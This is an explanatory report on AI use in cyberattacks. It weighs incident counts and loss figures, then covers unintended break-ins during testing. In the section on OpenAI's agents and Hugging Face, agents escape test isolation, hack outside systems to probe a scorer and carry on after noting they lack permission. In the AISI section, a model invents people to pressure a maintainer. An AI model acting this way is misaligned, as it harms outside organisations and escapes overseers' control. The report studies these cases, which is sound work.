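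Even so, one group can't be behind all of these attacks. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups among Cairn's users. The firewall attackers spoke Russian, and the BOSSAI operator worked from Taiwan. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America whose operators adopted AI agents independently of each other. The method is probably not very hard to discover, since unconnected people arrived at it within a year.

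The tools are easy to get. Cairn is free and can run on cheap open-weight models. How much skill an attacker needs is harder to judge, because the cases differ. The firewall attackers were weak hackers who reached hundreds of devices but struggled against any real defence. The BOSSAI operator, however, could build an elaborate system of agents, and the operator of the Cairn campaign had automated the supply of targets. So a beginner with AI can probably attack many badly protected targets, but the campaigns that adapt to each victim still seem to have been run, or at least set up, by someone fairly competent.

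## How common is this, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Nobody knows what share of cyberattacks involves AI, because nobody can currently count every attack or establish how the attackers carried out each one. Many victims never notice an attack, or never report it, and a deceptive email can look much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it.

The published figures are all partial counts, and they range from about 2% to 80% depending on what each source counted. Two sources, Anthropic's study of accounts it banned and a public database of reported attacks, describe their design in enough detail to be useful.

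### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated safeguards or human investigators noticed them. For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched the actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which gave them 13,873 actions to analyse.

Developing malware was the most common use, with 560 accounts (67% of the total). Nearly as many (64.7%) used Claude to disguise malicious files or code, and more than half got help with collecting data from victims' computers or interfering with security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Most of the activity was preparation, or work that a program written in advance could do.

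Four in five of the accounts had used Claude Code, a programming agent. Most of these people seem to have used it to write malware rather than to have it carry out attacks. People who used Claude Code scored no higher for risk than people who used the ordinary chat window.

The researchers chose accounts that they could classify, so the 832 don't represent everyone Anthropic banned, let alone attackers in general. Someone who works with Claude for weeks leaves much more to classify than someone who asks for one malicious script and loses the account ten minutes later. This selection may partly explain why the median account used Claude for 16 different techniques. One person can also hold several accounts, and a gang can share one, so the number of accounts isn't a count of attackers. Nor do the percentages show how many of the 832 ever led to a break-in.

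Guru and colleagues were most struck by the rise in the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up threat, the model's contribution and harm. It measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it scored 100 because its harness let Claude chain them together.

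Better detection could produce a rise like this even if attackers didn't change what they do. Suppose 100 low-risk and 100 higher-risk people misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 60 of the low-risk people and 30 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then gets better at noticing live break-ins. In the second half it again catches 60 low-risk people but now catches 76 higher-risk ones, so 56% of the banned accounts are higher-risk. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed to the actual rise in their data. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, so a change to those could affect both who got into the study and how high they scored.

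Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed too. Between the two halves, use of Claude to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and use to send out stolen data automatically rose by 6.2%, while use to develop attack tools fell by 12%. Attackers usually list accounts after getting in, so this fits a move towards live operations. But the shifts were modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same all year. A modest shift can still move many accounts over a threshold if many were just below it.

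The rise is believable, especially because other companies reported more attacks by agents in the months that followed, but its size deserves much less weight. A rising share also can't establish Guru and colleagues' other conclusion, that more people were misusing Claude, because the share can rise while the number of people misusing it falls.

### A database of published attacks

The database *AI Hacking Incidents* counts attacks instead of accounts. Its creator, the security writer Daniel Miessler, says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he wanted to learn how much attackers really use AI, and that the database has certainly missed some incidents and got others wrong. Each entry is one operation that an AI provider, a security company, a government or the press has described, and in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. The database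 had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 197 of the 289 incidents, AI only assisted a person. Another 67 were semi-autonomous, and in 25 the AI ran the attack on its own.

At the same pace, 2026 will end with about 200 incidents, two and a half times as many as 2025. Some of that growth is surely real, but more companies now look for AI in attacks and publish what they find. Miessler also put the database together in the autumn of 2026, when that year's reports were presumably the easiest to find. One publication can create several entries, so a busy month in the database may only mean that one company published a long report. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI named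 together on one day in February.

The share of incidents in which AI did attack work rose from nothing to 45%. More reporting doesn't easily explain this, since it should bring in both kinds of attack. Changing ideas of what is newsworthy could explain part of it. All five entries from 2023 are deceptions with a faked face or voice, and in early 2024 it was still news that a spy had asked ChatGPT for help with a script. By late 2026 such requests were routine, and a security company with an agent attack to describe had little reason to write about them. But GTG-1002 and the Cairn campaign have no known equivalent in 2024, so changes in news judgment can't explain the whole rise.

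The database also grades the evidence for each incident, with 146 rated "confirmed", 110 "strong" and 33 "suspected". "Confirmed" means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has direct evidence such as a provider's logs or prompts recovered from a server. It doesn't require a second party to have checked the story. "Strong" means that a credible company or agency inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence and attackers' own boasts. The grades don't measure whether the attack worked, and one confirmed entry is a fraudster's attempt to fool an employee of the password company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice.

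The number of independent publishers behind each incident is a better guide to how far the record can be trusted. Only 57 of the 289 incidents, about one in five, have two or more. Another 201 have just one, and 31 are known only through some other incident database. People complained that the GTG-1002 account depended entirely on one company's word, and the same complaint applies to most of the record. Often only one company has access to the evidence, so having a single source doesn't make an account false, but it does mean that mistakes can go uncorrected. Two large security companies had to correct their reports on the PHP flaws, even though the whole industry was watching that story.

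The two datasets differ widely on how AI is used in attacks. In Anthropic's study, 6.5% of accounts used AI to move through a network, while in the database AI did attack work in 45% of this year's incidents. Part of the gap exists because attack work includes more than moving through a network. Most of the rest probably comes from selection, since Anthropic sees a lot of routine misuse that nobody would write up, and the database contains only what somebody thought worth publishing. Anthropic's study is therefore the better guide to how people usually misuse AI, at least if they use Claude, while the database is more useful for checking whether a particular kind of misuse has ever happened.

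Miessler also keeps an index of 154 open-source harnesses for hacking. Fourteen of them have turned up in real attacks by 26 groups, and Miessler links seven to confirmed breaches. The count of 26 groups is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out attackers who built their own harness, as GTG-1002 did, and attackers nobody has noticed.

### What the losses add up to

A count of incidents gives a stolen database and a failed phone call the same weight, which is a reason to look at financial losses instead. The best-known figure comes from the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, the first to separate out complaints related to AI. It recorded 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI featured in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

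The $893 million total consists mostly of losses to deception, so it does not measure the cost of AI hacking. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the FBI's examples: fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents, and bogus videos of public figures or relatives. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million, or about 70% of the total.

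The FBI's $893 million figure is not a very firm measure of AI fraud. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the category as complaints that "contained references to" AI. Complaints usually come from victims, who may not know how the scam worked. Someone fooled by a good voice clone may never suspect one, and the FBI itself said the figure could be too low.

But a complaint can also mention AI only because the scammer did. Sophos investigated a case in which a British victim lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake "AI-powered" investment platform, after months of AI-themed lessons in a messaging app. A different person seems to have played each of the friendly characters in the group chats, following a script. A complaint about this scam would almost certainly mention AI because the scammers used it to attract the victim, but people seem to have done most of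 the work.

In the FBI's figures, complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $39,900. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts cyber-enabled fraud as a whole at about 453,000 complaints and a little over $17.7 billion, or roughly $39,100 per complaint. So these totals give no sign that a fraud costs its victim more when AI is involved. If AI is adding to losses, it is probably by increasing the number of frauds, but the AI category is only a year old, so it can't show whether that has happened.

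According to an IBM report cited by CTV News, AI "drove" one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026. CTV News doesn't define "drove", which could mean that an AI agent broke in by itself or that a thief used a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email. The experts it interviewed favour the weaker reading. Jud Dressler, of the cyber insurance company Resilience, said criminals use AI at every stage but that the attack is "still kind of being run by the human".

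The stronger reading also fits poorly with the public record. Organisations suffer many thousands of data breaches a year, so a quarter of them would be thousands. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists only 13 cases from 2025 in which AI did attack work. Many attacks are never published, but it isn't plausible that agents carried out thousands of break-ins and left only 13 published cases. One breach in four may be a fair estimate of how often attackers had some help from AI, but it can't measure how often AI did the breaking in.

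Security professionals widely use Verizon's annual report on data breaches, but some of the 2026 edition's material on AI came from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data on banned accounts, then added a twelfth month for their own study. Finding the same pattern in both publications therefore doesn't independently confirm it. Sophos points out that the Verizon report also documented PromptLock, which was thought to be criminal ransomware but turned out to be a university prototype.

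Anthropic's study is also counted in a third place, the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's entry for the study is *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). Its summary, labelled "AI generated", adds that the surge in AI-assisted attacks contributed to major hacks, especially of cryptocurrency businesses. The study's three key findings mention no such hacks. Anyone who adds up incidents from several trackers risks counting this one set of logs more than once, with new claims attached.

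Even with better definitions, it would still be hard to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI. During one ransomware negotiation, criminals from the DragonForce group sent their victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data and the legal trouble it could cause. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote it. If a victim pays because of such an analysis, AI has helped bring in the money, even if it played no part in the break-in. A running total has to either include the whole ransom or leave it out, and both would be misleading.

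### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The highest figure in circulation came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Its summary stated that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. MIT has since withdrawn the paper, but its reasoning is worth examining because the mistake in it is easy to make.

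The paper labelled certain criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups, without checking each attack for AI. This gave 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks on its list, or 80.83%. But a group that uses AI may not use it in every attack. The paper names eight groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the whole result depends on eight yes-or-no decisions about which groups use AI.

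The evidence for several of those decisions was poor. For four groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta), the paper cites advisories from CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of these advisories mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page with a headline warning that Akira was "poised" to use AI in 2025, which is no evidence about attacks in the two years before. Taking these groups out changes the answer a good deal:

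| Groups counted as users of AI | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2,272 | 81% |
| Without the four that rest on CISA advisories | 565 | 20% |
| Without Akira as well | 251 | 9% |

Even 9% is too high, because it still counts every attack by the remaining three groups. Some ransomware groups had tried AI, as the authors suspected. *AI Hacking Incidents* has entries from 2024 for both Black Basta and FunkSec, another of the eight. But a single documented use doesn't show that AI drove 155 or 74 attacks. The paper also cites WannaCry as an AI-powered attack, although that worm contained no AI.

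The number spread anyway. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the MIT paper "absolutely ridiculous", and by 31 October MIT had taken it offline.

According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that ransomware groups were using AI more and that people should find a way to measure this use. The second point is hard to dispute. Techzine reported concerns about a conflict of interest, since two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration.

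Beaumont argued that companies investigating break-ins keep finding the same old entry methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed ransomware by 2025. It is weaker evidence that criminals weren't using AI, because a stolen password works the same way whether or not AI helped to steal it. Beaumont went further in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, declaring that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That claim held until the JadePuffer case the next summer.

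### What criminals tell one another

Researchers can also study what criminals write to each other. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) did this in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025, selected 3,203 for close reading, and later extended the data to July 2026.

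The researchers found much interest in AI but little change. Members who could already program used it for ordinary coding, in place of a search engine or a cheat sheet. Beginners mostly failed to get working attack tools out of it and did better with the ready-made scripts that criminals already share. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone finding a new software flaw with a language model. In discussions of hacker chatbots, people mostly asked for free access. The developers of one such chatbot complained about their press coverage and wrote that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

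AI made more difference when forum members used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising money, run social media bots, or keep up conversations in romance scams. Many of these schemes earned very little per victim or page, so their operators had automated them long before language models existed. Even with AI, the operators reported doing a lot of manual work.

Many forum members started using Claude for programming from January 2026, much as legitimate software developers did. They still used it mainly for generic code, and those who discussed agents mostly wanted them for dull administrative jobs and for running bots. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence up to mid-2026 of major disruption on the hacking side of this underground economy.

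Anthropic found hundreds of accounts developing malware, while the Cambridge-led team found little success among forum users. The two were probably looking at different people. Anyone can join the forums, which attract beginners and small-time fraudsters. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see into invitation-only groups, and they left states and serious organised crime out of the study. The accounts that asked Claude for malware also may not have got malware that works.

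People with a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that if many criminals had succeeded, a trade in tools and guides would have sprung up on the forums, as it has for earlier techniques. This is convincing evidence that AI hasn't spread through the criminal world, but much weaker evidence against a few capable operators, who don't need a market. The Cairn campaign, which broke into about 100 companies, seems to have been the work of one person or a small group, and it began more than two months after the forum data end. So even if hardly any criminals run agents, those few could be responsible for a lot of victims.

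Sophos has monitored criminal forums since 2023 and has also found that criminals are adopting AI gradually, like any other new tool. Some forum members dismiss it, and others worry that it will take away their work writing malware. One recruiter, who had previously hired call-centre staff for phishing, was looking for somebody good at writing prompts. Sophos sells protection against these criminals and has no obvious reason to understate the threat. Academics who distrust security companies' reports have reached a similar conclusion, which makes the finding much more credible.

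The forum study shows how searching for AI cases can make them seem more common than they are. Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out discussions of AI-assisted programming and hacking. These were longer and more detailed than the rest, and on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" impression, because the model had found what the researchers told it to look for. Random samples showed that such discussions were a small part of forum activity. *AI Hacking Incidents* has the same limitation because it is designed to include only attacks that involve AI. However many it lists, it can't show what proportion of all attacks they make up.

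### Who gets caught, and who gets written up

Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Hughes and colleagues think that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon", and the MIT paper is an extreme example. Commercial interest doesn't always lead to exaggeration, though. Sophos cites GuidePoint, a security company that called worries about criminals with "fully autonomous ransom-bots" overstated, and Recorded Future, another company, which placed most AI malware at the first three levels of its maturity scale. Companies that investigate break-ins also have a reputation to protect among professionals who would notice false claims.

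AI providers have a different blind spot, since they see only the use of their own models. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in 119 of its 289 cases, but ranking AI companies by how often their models appear would be misleading. A provider that investigates misuse thoroughly and publishes long reports will appear more often than one that never looks for it, even if criminals use both companies' models equally.

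Careless attackers are heavily over-represented in the counts. Fagerland could read the Cairn operators' instructions because they had left their panels open, and Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. Sophos learned about the dozen agents testing malware against its products because the attacker's framework was on a device its analysts could examine. Sophos calls that case unusual and says that in many incidents, its products' records show no trace of AI even when attackers have used it. It infers that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. Sophos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

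People who leave their servers open are probably less skilled, on average, than people who don't. The public cases may therefore make attacks by AI look clumsier than they generally are. A noisy agent may also get more attention than a patient human intruder who achieves more.

Some attacks are also more likely to be discovered than others. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, while a spy tries to stay undetected. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the group was using Claude, and would not have noticed it if the group had used another developer's model. Victims often prefer to keep quiet too, as most of those in the Cairn campaign did.

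These biases affect different kinds of attack differently, so they don't cancel out. The count of 197 AI-assisted attacks is almost certainly far too low, because help with an email or a script usually leaves no trace, and few people would bother to report it if it did. Attacks that AI runs on its own are much more likely to attract attention, so a smaller share of them may be missing from the count of 25. A few of the 25 may not belong there, if people stepped in more often than the reports suggest. The counts put the autonomous share at about one AI attack in twelve, but the true share is probably much smaller.

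A proper rate would have to come from people who investigate break-ins of every kind. Companies such as Sophos, whose analysts look into thousands of incidents a year, could record in each case whether they looked for signs of AI and what they found. Their figures would still miss AI help that leaves no trace, but unlike the databases, they would include attacks where investigators looked for AI and found none.

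## Have AI systems attacked computers without being told to?

AI agents have broken into companies that nobody told them to attack, and some of the most widely reported AI break-ins of 2026 happened this way. News reports often mention these break-ins alongside cases like GTG-1002 and the Cairn campaign, because the agents did many of the same things. A break-in is misuse if a person wanted it, and unintended behaviour if the agent broke in while doing something else the person wanted.

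In the most serious unintended cases, people had told AI agents to hack a practice target in a test, but the agents then attacked outsiders' systems.

A criminal's agent can also do things its owner probably didn't want, as when one destroyed a victim's data in the campaign against online retailers. That is still misuse, because a person had set out to rob the victim.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

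On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an "autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had detected and studied the attack largely with its own AI. It did not know whose agents they were, and it reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent".

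OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got round both restrictions and began sharing discoveries on an improvised message board. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

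OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

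The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face gave a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR's explanation is probably more accurate because it draws on the agents' messages. In both accounts, no one at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

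Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway to help the others. One paused because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board around the start of the attack joined, at least briefly. That percentage doesn't apply to AI agents in general, since the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

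METR's numbers are approximate. Its researchers had six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. They agreed on the questions with OpenAI, but the company set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report.

#### The damage and the late discovery

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data and login details. They also entered an application that someone was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's statement that the incident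 did not affect customer data, because that statement concerns OpenAI's own customers.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July. It had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

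OpenAI already had a monitoring system that scans models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it tests its more capable models with tools. It also paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened the isolation of its test systems, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

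#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

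According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public record of unintended behaviour is much less complete than it seemed. It is unclear from the coverage what counted as losing control, or how many of the incidents affected anyone outside OpenAI.

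OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet decided who is right. The dispute is about how OpenAI supervised its agents and described its safety practices, not about whether it intended to steal from Hugging Face.

### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve hacking challenges on practice networks. In ten of those attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

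In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on alert people rather than technical barriers. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped all runs within about an hour.

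Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond it. Others had everything needed to solve it but still went after real targets.

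Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought the people were part of the exercise, but its answers to direct questions in experiments make this explanation much less convincing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by recreating the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, which was true in these experiments, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

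AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving agents internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### Claude on real websites

The third disclosure involved much less serious behaviour. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had:

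- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- reached data that required payment or an access token
- got round limits on a tool it used for opening web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic reported "minimal real-world impact" and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check its judgement of the harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

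Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

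One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had a complete record of this break-in by its own model but did not notice it for seven months, which is a reason to think that other organisations running agents have missed break-ins too.

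### A warning, or a badly run test?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". On this reading, the July test revealed a tendency in capable agents that could reappear wherever people use them. The agents kept looking for ways to succeed after the permitted ones had run out, and many continued after recognising that they had no permission. At AISI, the model deceived real people without anyone suggesting it.

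Others blame the people who ran the tests rather than the model. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The Next Web similarly judged that the cause of Anthropic's four incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". On this view, testers gave agents a hacking task, removed the usual protections, left them a way to reach the outside world and didn't watch them closely enough. California makes a version of this argument in its case against OpenAI. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

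There is good evidence that the tests were to blame. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic likewise thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

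But bad test design is only part of the explanation. A human penetration tester given an impossible exercise and an unsupervised internet connection would be expected to report the problem rather than break into another company. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked. Some of the October cases also came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, though their effects were small.

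The two readings are compatible, since poor supervision gave the agents an opportunity and their own behaviour determined what they did with it. They differ mostly on who is responsible and what should be done. OpenAI benefits if the episodes are treated as a warning to the whole industry, because that spreads the blame, while the state suing it benefits if they are treated as negligence. The strongest reason not to dismiss the episodes as testing mistakes is that such mistakes will keep happening. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all employ specialists in this danger, and all three got something wrong. An ordinary company that gives an agent access to its systems will probably make more mistakes and keep poorer records.

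### What the episodes say about deliberate attacks

The Hugging Face break-in fails the first test of the feared scenario because no person had a harmful aim, so it is no evidence that criminals or states are doing the same thing. It passes the next two tests because the agents did the attack work and got past a real company's defences. On scale, it involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, but only one main victim.

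This case is stronger evidence of what agents can do. The agents found and used flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. By May, Google had publicly linked criminals' use of AI to this kind of attack only once. If someone deliberately gave equally capable agents a criminal task, the agents would not have to go beyond their instructions to carry out an attack.

Few criminals could have matched the agents' advantages, however. The agents had an unreleased model, reduced safeguards, OpenAI's computing power and working Hugging Face login details they found exposed online. Nobody has published the cost of the attack, but METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of AI just to study it, compared with the roughly $5,000 that Fagerland estimated for the entire Cairn campaign. That gap may not last, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities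 soon.

A runaway test and a deliberate attack can look the same to the victim. For five days, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in but not that the system belonged to OpenAI. If OpenAI had never made the connection, or had kept quiet, the break-in might well have been publicly recorded as the work of an unknown criminal. In the Cairn and GTG-1002 cases, investigators could tell that the attacks were deliberate because they could read what the operators had told their agents to do. When investigators don't have the instructions, and there is no ransom demand or other sign of what the attacker wanted, evidence that an agent carried out the attack doesn't establish that a person intended it.

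## What holds these attacks back, and are the limits weakening?

AI agents have broken into shops, payment companies and universities, but no publicly known attack has come close to shutting down a country's banks or hospitals. Five things limit these attacks: what the models can do, whether attackers can get hold of the best ones, how easily defenders notice an attack, how hard it is to turn a break-in into money or lasting damage, and what defenders do with the same tools. The first of these limits weakened the most in 2026.

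### What the models can do

AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an AI agent gets a goal and must plan the attack, carry out every step and recover from its own mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other requires a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

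Both networks were small and undefended, and the agent started with a foothold inside. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate network. AISI has since built a much harder range called Zero Energy and published the first results on 1 December.

| Simulated network | Design | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small corporate network with weak defences and a planted route | Mythos Preview (newer version) 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
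| Cooling Tower | Undefended industrial control system | Mythos Preview (newer version) 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Research company with strong security controls and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two successful models found routes through the network that its builders had not intended. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents' only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is more than the roughly $50 per breach in the Cairn campaign, but it would be unlikely to deter a criminal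 with a valuable target.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took five hours and that AISI took five months to build the network. Some coverage misread these figures as showing that the model had done in five hours what took people five months.

Zero Energy also had no security team, only automated security software, so the test can't show whether anyone would have caught the agents. It had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A set-up error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outside, though they still had no passwords. So the results are strong evidence that these models can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from the internet.

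In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could raise the scores. On the first two ranges, scores rose by about the same amount each time the computing budget doubled and showed no sign of levelling off.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability on real software and hardware, found that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenges in its top difficulty group, "Elite". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI system.

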